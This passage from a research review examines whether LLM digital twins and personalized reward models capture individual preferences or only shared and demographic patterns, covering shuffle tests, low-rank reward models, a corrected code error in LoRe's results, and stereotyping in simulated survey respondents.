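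Results in an appendix cast doubt on whether the whole gain came from understanding individuals better. Deng and colleagues also trained small decision trees on the first group's purchase answers. A tree that received product features and each person's scores on the two traits was right 68.5 percent of the time. When the researchers assigned the trait scores to the wrong people, it was still right 65.2 percent of the time, so only 3.3 percentage points depended on matching the scores to the right person. Another tree, which used the seven raw answers, was right 65.8 percent of the time and made exactly the same predictions when those answers were assigned to the wrong people.

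Both trees with mismatched information therefore outperformed the language model with the correct information. The trees had an advantage because they learned from actual purchase answers, but their results still show how much accuracy can come from predicting which products people generally buy. The written rule could have helped GPT-5.4-nano in the same way, by making it more or less likely to predict a purchase. Shuffling the personas for the language model would have tested this, but Deng and colleagues did not do so.

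The method also produced no detectable improvement on Twin-2K-500's experiments on judgment and decision-making with any of the nine traits the researchers tried. Decision trees trained on the related survey answers did slightly worse than predicting the average answer to each question.

In a separate study, *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, the same research group (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) kept more of the record but reorganized it. A model sorted each person's survey history into three profiles, which described their background, how they make decisions, and what they value, including their budget and attitudes to risk. For 100 people, predictions from the profiles were 1.27 percentage points more accurate than predictions from the raw transcript with GPT-5.4-nano, and 1.19 points more accurate with GPT-5.4-mini.

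Most of the improvement came from the profile of what people value. Adding it to the other two profiles raised accuracy on the purchase questions by 3.40 points with the smaller model and 2.60 with the larger. The profile of how people make decisions did not detectably improve overall accuracy, and letting the model draw bolder inferences from the survey history did not help either. This supports the idea that relevance matters, because budgets and tastes are more closely connected to purchases than reasoning style is. But Ye and colleagues compared different descriptions of the same people, so their main results do not show whether any description beats a prediction that ignores the person.

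Comparing predictions with a guess that everyone gives the most common answer can change how impressive a result looks. In one example from *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026), predictions based on short text personas were correct for 50 of 54 people. But 47 of the 54 had given the same answer, so predicting that answer for everyone would have been correct for only three fewer people. On a more divisive question, predictions from the personas were correct for 41 of 58 people.

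### Posts, search histories and computer activity

An assistant is more likely to have records of what a user has written, searched for or done than answers to a 500-question survey, which are rarely available. These records might be more relevant to its work than personality tests, but the assistant has to infer the user's preferences from them.

The Facebook study by Di Cursi and colleagues tests whether users' posts improve personality predictions by comparing predictions made from the posts with general expectations about how people score and with the model's answers without any posts. In many of the configurations tested, the predictions stayed close to one of these baselines even when the average error was low. The evidence of individual prediction was most convincing for GPT-4, but only for some personality traits.

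Other work tries to infer facts about users rather than their answers to new questions. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) studies what AI conversations reveal, but it also includes a test in which a language model read people's Google searches and guessed their education and their vote in India's 2024 election. A fair baseline for such guesses would assign everyone the most common education level or the most popular party. Even perfect guesses would give an assistant only a demographic persona, and demographic facts explained just 2.19 percent of the variance in deviations in the Columbia study.

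Computer activity can provide more specific evidence. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, 2025) presents a system that observes a user's screen, writes statements about their behavior, knowledge, beliefs and preferences, and rates its confidence in each. It can infer from messages with a friend, for instance, that the user is preparing to attend a wedding. An assistant can use that inference to help with travel plans or hold back unimportant notifications.

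A survey taken earlier would miss facts about the user's present situation, such as a wedding next month. Inferred preferences are harder to evaluate, because a statement such as "prefers clear instructions" is true of nearly everyone. A user could confirm a whole list of such statements even if none of them distinguished that user from others. To test for this, users could rate statements written about someone else as well as statements written about them, which would apply the shuffle to descriptions instead of survey answers.

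## Do personalized reward models learn what individual users prefer?

Most evidence from real users so far suggests that personalized reward models do not learn what individual users prefer. They often predict choices between AI replies better than general reward models do, but much of the improvement seems to come from preferences that users share. In a study that separated shared preferences from individual ones, the individual part contributed nothing measurable.

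Survey tests of digital twins can't show whether personalized reward models learn individual preferences. A digital twin predicts a person's answer from a description that may have little to do with the question, while a personalized reward model predicts a user's choices between AI replies from the user's earlier choices of the same kind. Relevant information seems to help predict survey answers, so reward models might have an easier task. But they usually have much less data on each person than the digital twins had. Participants in PRISM, a widely used dataset of choices between AI replies, had only 5.7 conversations on average.

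### How a reward model represents a user

The standard Bradley–Terry model uses the same scores for everyone. A personalized version gives each user *u* their own:

P(*u* prefers A to B) = σ(*r<sub>u</sub>*(*x*, A) − *r<sub>u</sub>*(*x*, B)),

where *x* is the request.

Few users make enough choices to train a whole reward model, so most methods share nearly everything between users. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, adapted an idea from recommender systems, which often describe each film by a few qualities and each viewer by how much they care about them. A recommender can learn the qualities of each film separately because its catalog is limited. The number of possible AI replies is astronomically large, so LoRe calculates the qualities from the text:

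*r<sub>u</sub>*(*x*, *y*) = *e*(*x*, *y*)<sup>⊤</sup> *V w<sub>u</sub>*.

Here *e*(*x*, *y*) is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces internally when it processes request *x* and reply *y*. The table *V* converts the embedding into *K* scores, and the user's weights *w<sub>u</sub>* combine those scores into one reward. If the embedding has 4,096 numbers and *K* is 8, all users share the 32,768 numbers in *V*, and each user adds only 8 weights. Researchers call this a low-rank model because a few scores must account for all differences between users.

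Suppose *K* is 2 and the scores happen to measure detail and warmth. Reply A gets 3 for detail and 1 for warmth, while reply B gets 1 and 2.

| User | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Reward for A | Reward for B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 80% |
| Jon | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 40% |

Training finds the *K* scores that best explain the recorded choices. These scores are unlabeled and may not match any quality a person would recognize.

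### Fitting the weights and adding a new user

Training adjusts *V* and everyone's weights together to fit the recorded choices. If *D* is the reward for the chosen reply minus the reward for the rejected one, each choice adds a loss of

log(1 + e<sup>−*D*</sup>),

which is small when the model strongly favors the reply the user chose. LoRe averages the loss within each user, so people who made many choices don't dominate.

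To add a new user, LoRe keeps *V* fixed and finds the weights that minimize the loss on that person's choices. Because it estimates only these weights, it might work with only a few comparisons. The weights must be zero or more and add up to 1, so a model with eight scores has only seven free numbers to estimate. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) reduces the work further by using two base reward functions, trained so that a single adjustment step adapts the model to a new user.

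Even seven numbers can be too many to estimate from a few comparisons. If Iris chooses the more detailed reply in all five of her comparisons, the loss may be lowest when detail gets all the weight and warmth gets none. But five choices are weak evidence that she doesn't care about warmth at all.

Variational methods deal with this by estimating a range of plausible preferences for each user. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, called VRF, turns each past choice into an estimate *μ<sub>i</sub>* with a variance *σ<sub>i</sub>*², then combines them as

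*μ<sub>u</sub>* = Σ (*μ<sub>i</sub>*/*σ<sub>i</sub>*²) / Σ (1/*σ<sub>i</sub>*²).

VRF combines an estimate of 0.8 (variance 0.1) and an estimate of 0.2 (variance 0.5) into 0.7, because the more certain estimate counts five times as much. It then compares the result with a set of preference patterns shared by all users to get the user's weights.

Other methods describe the user in words. *P-GenRM* (2026), for example, has a language model write several scoring schemes for a user, then combines the resulting scores with scores from schemes written for similar users.

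### Separating shared preferences from individual ones

A model with per-user weights can outperform a general reward model without learning anything about individuals, because its shared part may simply suit these users and requests better. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measured the two parts separately by splitting each user's weights:

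*w<sub>u</sub>* = *w̄* + *δ<sub>u</sub>*.

The per-user term *δ<sub>u</sub>* is the user's departure from the shared term *w̄*. After training, the researchers could set every *δ<sub>u</sub>* to zero and see how much accuracy the model lost. The shared term then acts as a baseline, like the item mean in surveys, except that it has to predict choices between replies nobody has compared before.

Training minimizes the average loss plus two penalties:

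*λ*<sub>pop</sub> ‖*V w̄*‖² + *λ<sub>δ</sub>* × (average of ‖*V δ<sub>u</sub>*‖² over all users).

The second penalty is a form of shrinkage that pulls each user toward the shared term unless their choices give enough evidence of a difference. Unlike LoRe's weights, the weights here can be negative, so one user can like a quality that another dislikes.

Eldagla and colleagues used two datasets that record who made each choice. PRISM contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often about values. Community Alignment covers 15,000 people in five countries. The main experiments used 200 English-language users from Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 choices each, and 1,029 users from PRISM, who had roughly a tenth as much data.

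On the Community Alignment dataset, the general reward model that supplied the embeddings predicted 64.0 percent of the choices left out of training, and the new method predicted about 67.0 percent. The per-user terms contributed −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across training runs, so the whole 3.0-point gain came from the shared term.

In another test, the researchers predicted each user's choices with a model fitted to a different, randomly chosen user. On both datasets, this was about as accurate as using the user's own model. In the equivalent test for digital twins, shuffling the twins among the people they represented did make their predictions worse.

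The penalty might have caused this result by suppressing real differences. The researchers chose its strength using a separate set of choices, and selected the strongest value they had tried at that stage. They therefore repeated the experiment with weaker penalties, stronger penalties and none. Without a penalty, the per-user terms contributed −0.12 points, again within the variation between runs. They also did not help the 141 users with at least 200 choices, or the 37 with at least 250.

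Training on different users from the same dataset also made little difference. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and trained a shared term on each. On new choices from the second half, the term from the first half was right 67.0 percent of the time and the term from the second half 67.2 percent. Changing the dataset mattered more. A shared term trained on PRISM was right only 59.8 percent of the time on Community Alignment, less than the general reward model. The method had adapted to a population and its requests, which can be useful, but not to individual users.

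The researchers also tested whether the per-user terms helped with new users. They trained the shared parts on 140 users, then fitted only *δ<sub>u</sub>* for each of 60 others.

| Choices from the new user | Shared term only | With per-user term | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

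The general reward model scored 63.8 percent on these users, so they benefited from the shared term as much as the original users did. Learning from their own choices never improved on that score. With 5 or 10 choices, the per-user terms seem to have mostly fitted noise.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a similar swap test on another task. Several personalized reward models each had to pick which of 64 candidate texts was closest to what a particular user had written. Giving each user someone else's fitted settings changed the result by at most 0.0008 on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap. Even if users' preferences differ, the swap may have had little effect because the language model had already received the user's profile when it wrote the candidates, so all 64 were personalized before the reward model compared them.

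### Can the method detect individual preferences?

A method that finds no individual preferences may be unable to detect them. To test for this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users, assigned each one qualities to like and dislike, and had them all judge the same pairs of replies. For 37 percent of the pairs, at least two users disagreed about which reply was better, so a single shared reward could not satisfy everyone.

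| Reward used to predict a user's choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| General reward model | 48.0% |
| One reward fitted to all users | 52.2% |
| Reward fitted to that user | 91.1% |
| The user's true planted reward | 100% |

The method clearly detected these preferences, but only about half of the fitted rewards were closer to the right user's planted reward than to any other user's.

In the other check, the researchers assigned real PRISM users to two groups with opposite preferences and altered the embeddings so that each person's choices reflected their group. Accuracy rose from 54 percent with no added preference to 83 percent at the lower of the two strengths they tried. PRISM therefore contains enough data per user to reveal a strong preference of this kind.

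But the planted preference was probably much easier to find than a typical real one. It was half as large as the typical total difference between the embeddings of two replies. If that difference were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, any one direction would account for about 1/64 of its length, so the planted preference was about 32 times larger than the typical difference along one direction. The users also formed just two groups, which let the method combine evidence from hundreds of people with identical tastes.

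### What the method could have missed

Weak preferences take many comparisons to detect. Suppose users in general are evenly divided between formal and casual replies, but Iris chooses the formal one 60 percent of the time. With *n* relevant comparisons, the standard error of her observed share is about

√(0.25/*n*).

With 15 comparisons, the standard error is 13 points, so a difference of 10 points could easily be chance. With 225, it is 3.3 points, which is small enough to detect such a difference. But if the two replies differ noticeably in formality in only one comparison out of five, only 45 of the 225 choices are useful, and the standard error is 7.5 points. The result from Community Alignment is therefore good evidence against strong, simple differences between users but weaker evidence against subtle ones, and the result from PRISM can rule out less.

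The model's form also limits its predictions. Each reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, and the researchers did not retrain the model that produced the embeddings. Its developers had trained it to judge which replies people generally prefer, so the embeddings may lack features that matter only to some users. The method would also have trouble predicting the preferences of a user who wants short answers about cooking and long ones about health, unless the embedding already represents that combination of topic and length.

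Eldagla and colleagues tested only one embedding model, and they describe their result as a limit on what their method can recover rather than proof that individual preferences don't exist. The standard deviation is small, at 0.19 points, but it mainly reflects differences between training runs, so a different sample of users could still give a somewhat different result.

### The error behind LoRe's earlier results

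Bose and colleagues originally reported much better results for LoRe. On PRISM, it was right 71.0 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for a non-personalized Bradley–Terry model. It did equally well for new users, even though they provided fewer than four examples each on average.

Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce these results after correcting the code that Bose and colleagues had released. The code stored the chosen reply as ordinary text and the rejected reply as a list, so the rejected reply reached the language model with brackets, quotation marks and commas. A reward model could identify the chosen reply from this punctuation alone. Correcting the error reduced accuracy on held-out choices from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, the same as the general reward model's.

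Eldagla and colleagues report that correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated the bug had affected the published figures. It isn't entirely clear how, because the released code scored 98 percent rather than the published 71. The extra punctuation also marked the rejected reply for every user, so it should have helped a non-personalized model just as much.

The researchers also corrected an error in how the code extracted the general reward model's scoring weights. They then compared both methods on the same Community Alignment data, and LoRe scored 3.2 points below the general reward model. LoRe correctly predicted 99.5 percent of the choices it had trained on but only 61 percent of new ones, which means it had largely memorized the training data.

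A separate comparison supports the corrected figures. VRF trained LoRe with a different language model and found that it scored 60.0 percent on PRISM, compared with 60.1 percent for a non-personalized model.

### Studies that found gains on real users

Published results are mixed on whether personalization helps. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) notes that some studies report an advantage over non-personalized models. Rezk, Pan and colleagues found that non-personalized models often do as well or better (*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, 2025).

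Some of the better evidence for an advantage comes from tests of VRF on two datasets from real people and one with simulated users. The second real dataset, TL;DR, records which of two summaries of a Reddit post a paid worker preferred. The table's last column gives the share of the non-personalized model's errors that VRF eliminated.

| Dataset | Users | Non-personalized model | VRF | Errors eliminated |
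|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Real | 60.1% | 61.8% | 4% |
| TL;DR, 150 training choices per user | Real | 60.9% | 62.9% | 5% |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | Simulated | 90.4% | 95.3% | 51% |

The gains on real users are small but larger than the usual variation between runs. VRF also retrained the whole language model instead of using fixed embeddings, so it might have found preferences that Eldagla and colleagues' method missed.

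The comparison doesn't show that individual preferences caused the gains, because VRF also differs from the non-personalized model in other ways, such as using a loss function that gives less weight to uncertain predictions. When the researchers replaced this function with the standard one, VRF's accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2 percent, below the non-personalized model's. VRF's lead over the next-best method for new PRISM users was also largest, at 1.9 points, when each user had provided only one comparison. One choice reveals very little about a person, so some of that lead probably came from a better model of the preferences users share. Running VRF with another user's choices would show how much.

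*P-GenRM* describes a reward model that writes scoring schemes in words. It reports an average gain over the best earlier method of 2.77 percent with an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.99 percent with a 70-billion-parameter model. The tests used real people's choices from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare AI replies. The new and earlier methods are both personalized, so these gains don't measure how much the information about each user contributed.

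A reward model can improve when given personal information without learning any individual's taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of replies to requests from their own ChatGPT histories. The language model had received facts and preferences from the person's past conversations for only one reply in each pair. People did not consistently prefer the personalized replies.

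| Instruction to the language model | Preferred the reply with memories | Preferred the reply without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The researchers then trained a reward model to predict these choices from 12 features, such as how relevant the memories were and whether the reply made unwarranted assumptions about the user. On pairs where the person had a strong preference, it was right 72.8 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for a language model asked to judge the replies directly. The reward model applied the same weights to everyone, and the researchers tested it only on people whose choices it had not trained on, so it learned a general rule about when people like an assistant to use their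 information. Such a rule could improve an assistant for most users even if nobody can predict how their tastes differ.

General rules for judging personalized replies also have limits. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models on human ratings of such replies, but the models' scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. Even trained annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so no single set of scores could have matched all their ratings.

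### Why constructed preferences are easier to predict

Personalized reward models predict preferences much better when researchers construct those preferences than when they come from real people. In PersonalLLM, ten existing reward models score every reply, and each simulated user's preferences are a weighted mixture of the ten scores, which is the structure a low-rank model assumes. The simulated users are also perfectly consistent, and in LoRe's version of the test they chose between the replies they liked most and least. Real people are harder to predict because they are inconsistent, may not fit the assumed structure, and often compare replies they like about equally. A high score on PersonalLLM therefore shows only that a method works if its assumptions are true.

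Other tests replace the user's preference with something easier to define. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward model a sample of someone's writing and has it pick the text closer to that person's style. The correct answer may be another text by the same author or a lightly reworded sample, while the wrong one may come from another author or a language model. This measures whether a model can recognize a writing style more than whether it can predict what a person wants from an assistant, since someone who writes long, formal emails may still prefer short, casual replies.

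*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is closer to ordinary use of an assistant. It starts with 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Every question comes with a rubric, a short list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. The researchers had Gemini-3-Flash write one answer that followed the rubric and another that avoided it. A reward model is correct if it scores the first answer higher.

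Gemini-3-Flash had the best result, 75.94 percent on the lifestyle questions. The models received no information about the user in this test, so the score doesn't measure personalization. Ma and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance results to an overlap between what individual users want and what makes an answer good in general. In one example, the rubric requires advice on communicating with a supervisor, which many people with the same problem would find useful. Differences in quality between the answers may also have helped the models. On society questions, human annotators gave answers that followed the rubric an average helpfulness rating of 4.97 out of 5, compared with 4.30 for answers that didn't.

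When Gemini-3-Flash also received the rubric, its accuracy rose to between 97.78 and 99.09 percent, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues call this version an oracle and argue that the gap of more than 20 points reflects the models' inability to infer and apply what each user wants. But the oracle doesn't have to infer anything, because its rubric is the same one the researchers used to write the two answers. Its accuracy shows that a model can apply a user's criteria once it has them, but not that anyone could work out those criteria from the user's history.

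Tests with users' actual histories suggest that it is difficult for reward models to learn what individual users prefer. Adding a user's ten most relevant past posts to the input made general reward models less accurate. Training another model to predict the rubric from the question and the posts restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level reached without a history, so the posts did contain some useful information.

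Ma and colleagues also got mixed results from reward models they trained for personalization. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, adding a profile improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons, but the effects were inconsistent with a 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller model, with standard Bradley–Terry training and no added profile, scored highest on each subject.

The benchmark can't test whether a reward model learns from a user's repeated choices, because each user appears only once. Ma and colleagues therefore had to modify methods designed to learn from such choices. One of them, PAL, normally learns a set of weights for each user, but they trained a network to predict those weights from the user's posts. The poor results of these methods on the benchmark are weak evidence of how they would perform with a real record of choices.

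Higher accuracy on the benchmark doesn't guarantee a better assistant. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to pick the best of 16 replies from a small language model, then checked the selected replies against the users' rubrics. The reward models' ranking on this test correlated at only 0.26 with their ranking on the benchmark, and with six models, a correlation that low could easily be chance. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy selected the second-best replies.

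### How consistently do people repeat their choices?

Predicting a user's preferences is difficult partly because people don't always choose the same reply twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and compared 75 pairs of replies again, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First choice | Chose the same reply again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
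| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

People's slight preferences were barely more consistent than a coin toss, though this comparison slightly understates their consistency because participants could also say that the replies were about the same. The researchers had chosen pairs with substantial differences, so people might be even less consistent about two ordinary replies. The sample is very small. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way.

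People's inconsistency when they judge the same pair twice also limits how accurately a model can predict their choices, as it does in surveys. If people lean toward one reply equally strongly on every pair, 68 percent agreement between their repeat judgments limits a perfect predictor to 80 percent accuracy. If they have firm preferences on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the limit is 68 percent. The true limit for these choices is probably between the two.

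People may judge how similar two replies are more consistently than they judge which one they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two AI replies on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. They gave the same overall similarity rating in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point. The comparison is only suggestive because these ratings and the choices above came from different tasks and small samples.

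If users in Community Alignment are about as consistent as the ten people who repeated their choices, even a perfect predictor would be right only 68 to 80 percent of the time. The shared term alone reached 67 percent, so a perfect predictor would improve on it by only 1 to 13 points. Some of that improvement would come from individual taste, but some would come from shared preferences that a better general model could learn. Separating the two would require many people to judge the same pairs more than once. The repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can't separate them, because each participant judged replies to their own requests.

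## When does a prediction about a person become a demographic stereotype?

A prediction based on someone's demographic group becomes a stereotype when an AI system treats it as that person's own preference. The system can err by applying an accurate group average to someone who differs from it, exaggerating the difference between groups, or portraying a group's members as more alike than they are. Each error needs its own test, because a system can make one without the others.

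### An accurate average for the wrong person

Suppose 60 percent of a group of 1,000 users want brief answers. An assistant that gives the whole group brief answers fails 400 people, even though its information about the group is accurate.

Group defaults can still reduce the number of failures. Suppose a second group of 1,000 leans the other way, with 400 people who want brief answers and 600 who want long ones.

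| Default | Failures in group A | Failures in group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answers for everyone | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Brief for group A, long for group B | 400 | 400 | 800 |

The group-based default helps 600 people in group B but harms the 400 who wanted brief answers and would have received them under the general default. These 400 get long answers only because other members of their group want them. A developer who looks only at the total would not notice that they are worse off.

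An assistant may also have to guess which group a user belongs to, for example from a name or a dialect. If its guesses are right 80 percent of the time, 56 percent of the people it assigns to group A want brief answers (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40). The default then fails 440 people in every 1,000, and the total across both groups rises from 800 to 880. Wrong guesses therefore cancel two-fifths of the benefit.

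### Exaggerated differences and uniform groups

Now suppose the assistant estimates that 90 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B want brief answers. The defaults don't change, so at first the assistant fails the same 800 people. The exaggeration causes harm when a user gives evidence of wanting something other than the default.

Suppose a user in group A asks for more detail, and people who want long answers are three times as likely to ask as people who want brief ones. Each request then divides the odds that the user wants brief answers by three. If the assistant starts with the correct estimate of a 60 percent chance that the user wants brief answers, one request lowers the odds from 3:2 to 1:2, which is enough for it to switch to long answers. If it starts with an exaggerated estimate of 90 percent, the odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, then 1:1, then 1:3, so the user has to ask three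 times. Exaggerated estimates therefore make the assistant slower to learn about people who differ from their group.

On a yes-or-no question, an average of 90 percent also means that the group's members mostly agree, so a prediction that exaggerates the size of the majority also makes the group look more uniform. On a rating scale, a prediction can do one without the other. The next table uses invented preferences for answer length, from 1 (very brief) to 7 (very long). The last column shows how often a random member of group A wants a longer answer than a random member of group B, if preferences follow a bell curve.

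| | Average in A | Average in B | Standard deviation within each group | Member of A wants the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real preferences | 3.6 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 35% |
| Exaggerated difference | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 8% |
| Members too alike | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 13% |

Both distortions hide most of the overlap between the groups. The group averages in the last row are correct, so a researcher who checked only averages would miss the problem.

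### Do detailed digital twins rely on demographics?

In the Columbia study, Peng and colleagues tested whether twins with a person's full record still answer like generic members of that person's demographic groups. They converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1, then measured how far the full-record twins' answers were from those of twins with only 14 demographic facts, twins with no personal information, and the real people.

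| Full-record twins compared with | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Twins with demographic facts only | 0.132 |
| Twins with no personal information | 0.175 |
| Real people | 0.252 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins rely heavily on demographics instead of the rest of the record. The distances alone do not establish this, because a predictor that used the record as well as possible could produce distances in the same order. Suppose the full record can explain 9 percent of the variance in people's deviations and demographic facts can explain 3 percent, both close to what conventional statistical methods achieved in the study. The best full-record predictions would then typically differ from the best demographic predictions by √(0.09 − 0.03), or 0.24 standard deviations, from the item mean by √0.09, or 0.30, and from people's real answers by √0.91, or 0.95.

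Even without any stereotyping, these ideal predictions would also be closer to the demographic predictions than to people's real answers. This is because both sets of predictions use the same demographic facts, while real answers contain much that no one could predict from the record.

There is better evidence that the language model relies too heavily on demographics. Demographic facts alone accounted for about half of what it captured, and a regression on the same records captured about twice as much as the model did. Adding the rest of the record did improve the per-item correlation, so the twins are more than demographic stereotypes, but they make poor use of the information that distinguishes people with the same demographics.

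### How large do models make the differences between groups?

The clearest evidence of exaggeration involves political parties. In the draft paper *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) gave language models the demographic and political details of respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey, and had the models answer 30 policy questions as those people. They then fitted the same regressions to the real and simulated answers to compare how strongly each characteristic predicted the answers. The models relied heavily on party, and there was much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately.

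The researchers also used each person's answers to place them on a single political scale. On this scale, 26 of the 27 models overstated the distance between Democrats and Republicans. The median overstatement was 120 percent for small models run locally and 262 percent for commercial cloud models, so greater capability did not remove the problem.

Results for the whole population can hide such errors. The table shows the gap between real support for a policy and the support GPT-3.5 simulated, averaged over the 30 questions.

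| Respondents | Number | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 |
| Democrats | 7,701 | 17.6 |
| Independents | 5,168 | 16.7 |
| Republicans | 4,804 | 29.5 |

The overall error was smaller than the error for any of the three groups. If the group errors had always pointed in the same direction, the overall error would have been about 21 points. It was half that because errors in opposite directions canceled out when the researchers combined the groups. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but errors can cancel in the same way in any simulation checked only against national totals.

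A model that always gives the more likely answer exaggerates the differences between parties, even when it has the correct percentages for each party. Exaggeration in simulated answers therefore doesn't prove that the model's information about the parties is wrong. Asking the models for probabilities on the same questions, instead of single answers, would show how much of the exaggeration remains.

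Pew Research Center, which surveys the US public, tested synthetic surveys against high-quality polls in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that surveys answered by digital twins estimated public opinion poorly. Another chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups.

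Models can also understate group differences. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models on ten surveys from the United States and Canada, with groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Different models sometimes distorted the same group's answers to the same question in different ways.

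Ratto also found that the models' answers for each group were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average answer. This is the item-mean baseline applied to groups instead of individuals, and a model can be less accurate than this baseline even when it ranks the groups correctly. If 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B support a policy, giving both groups the average of 50 percent is off by 10 points for each. A model that doubles the gap, estimating 70 and 30 percent, is also off by 10 points for each, and a model that exaggerates the gap further is less accurate than the average.

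*Necessary for What?* (2026) also found compression. It varied whose profile a model received, where the profile came from and how many facts it contained. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in their attitudes, most sharply for religious affiliation and ethnic origin.

The results may conflict because models give some characteristics too much weight and others too little. If a model relies mainly on party, it will exaggerate party differences and may miss differences between religious or ethnic groups that have little to do with party. This explanation fits the evidence from Shor and colleagues and from *Necessary for What?*, but not all of Ratto's. On specific questions, Ratto's models exaggerated differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity, while erasing group differences in access to services and other lived experience.

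A model may also respond to a characteristic that makes no difference to people's real answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested this with counterfactual swaps, which change one demographic fact in a profile and keep the rest the same. The models' answers changed with every demographic field they received, including in ways that the human data did not support. This is especially dangerous when a company uses synthetic respondents to check another system for bias, because the demographic effects in the simulated data could lead the company to certify a biased system as fair.

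### Do models make a group's members too alike?

According to Shor and colleagues, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson found that language models "flatten" identity groups by misrepresenting the diversity of views within them. A simulated group can then appear to share a single opinion.

The Columbia data support the same conclusion. The typical spread of the twins' answers was 63 percent of the human spread, so their variance was about 40 percent of the human variance. Demographics explain only a few percent of the variance in people's answers, so even erasing every difference between demographic groups would account for only a small part of the missing 60 percent. Almost all of the lost variation must therefore be disagreement among people with the same demographics.

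Smith reports that synthetic respondents in Pew's experiment made some answers look nearly universal and also exaggerated differences between subgroups. These errors can both result from giving each person the most likely answer. Questions with a clear national majority then appear nearly unanimous, and questions that divide the groups appear to show sharp conflict between them.

Models can also be overconfident about individuals. Shor and colleagues had the models rate their confidence in each predicted answer. GPT-5 mini rated 89 percent of its predictions as high-confidence, but only 72 percent of those matched the person's real answer. Claude 3 Haiku, the most accurate model overall, predicted 72 percent of all answers correctly, making about a third fewer errors than always predicting the majority opinion would. That is a useful improvement, but an assistant that treated such predictions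 as settled would be wrong about more than a quarter of them.

Some models' confidence ratings were more accurate. EXAONE 3.5 (32 billion parameters) gave high confidence ratings to only 40 percent of its predictions, and 81 percent of those were right, compared with 69 percent overall. Confidence ratings can therefore help determine when an assistant should not rely on a person's demographic group, but only if the developer first checks the ratings against people's actual answers.

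### Which people do models represent worst?

Several studies find larger errors for some groups than for others. Smith reports that synthetic surveys in Pew's experiment were especially error-prone for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults. In the comparison by Shor and colleagues, every model had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. GPT-5 mini's median error was 19 points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats, and the newer Gemini 3 Flash's was 33 and 20.

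The models' political leanings may be part of the explanation. In the Columbia study, the twins favored government regulation of fees and surcharges more than their human counterparts did, and were more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. If a model shifts everyone's answers toward one side, its errors will be largest for people on the other side.

Ratto found that models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The Columbia study found a similar pattern for education and income, but in twins of individual people. Peng and colleagues calculated each twin's accuracy across all the outcomes, then trained a statistical model to predict that accuracy from the person's demographics. When they varied one characteristic at a time in this model and held the others constant, predicted accuracy tended to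 be higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

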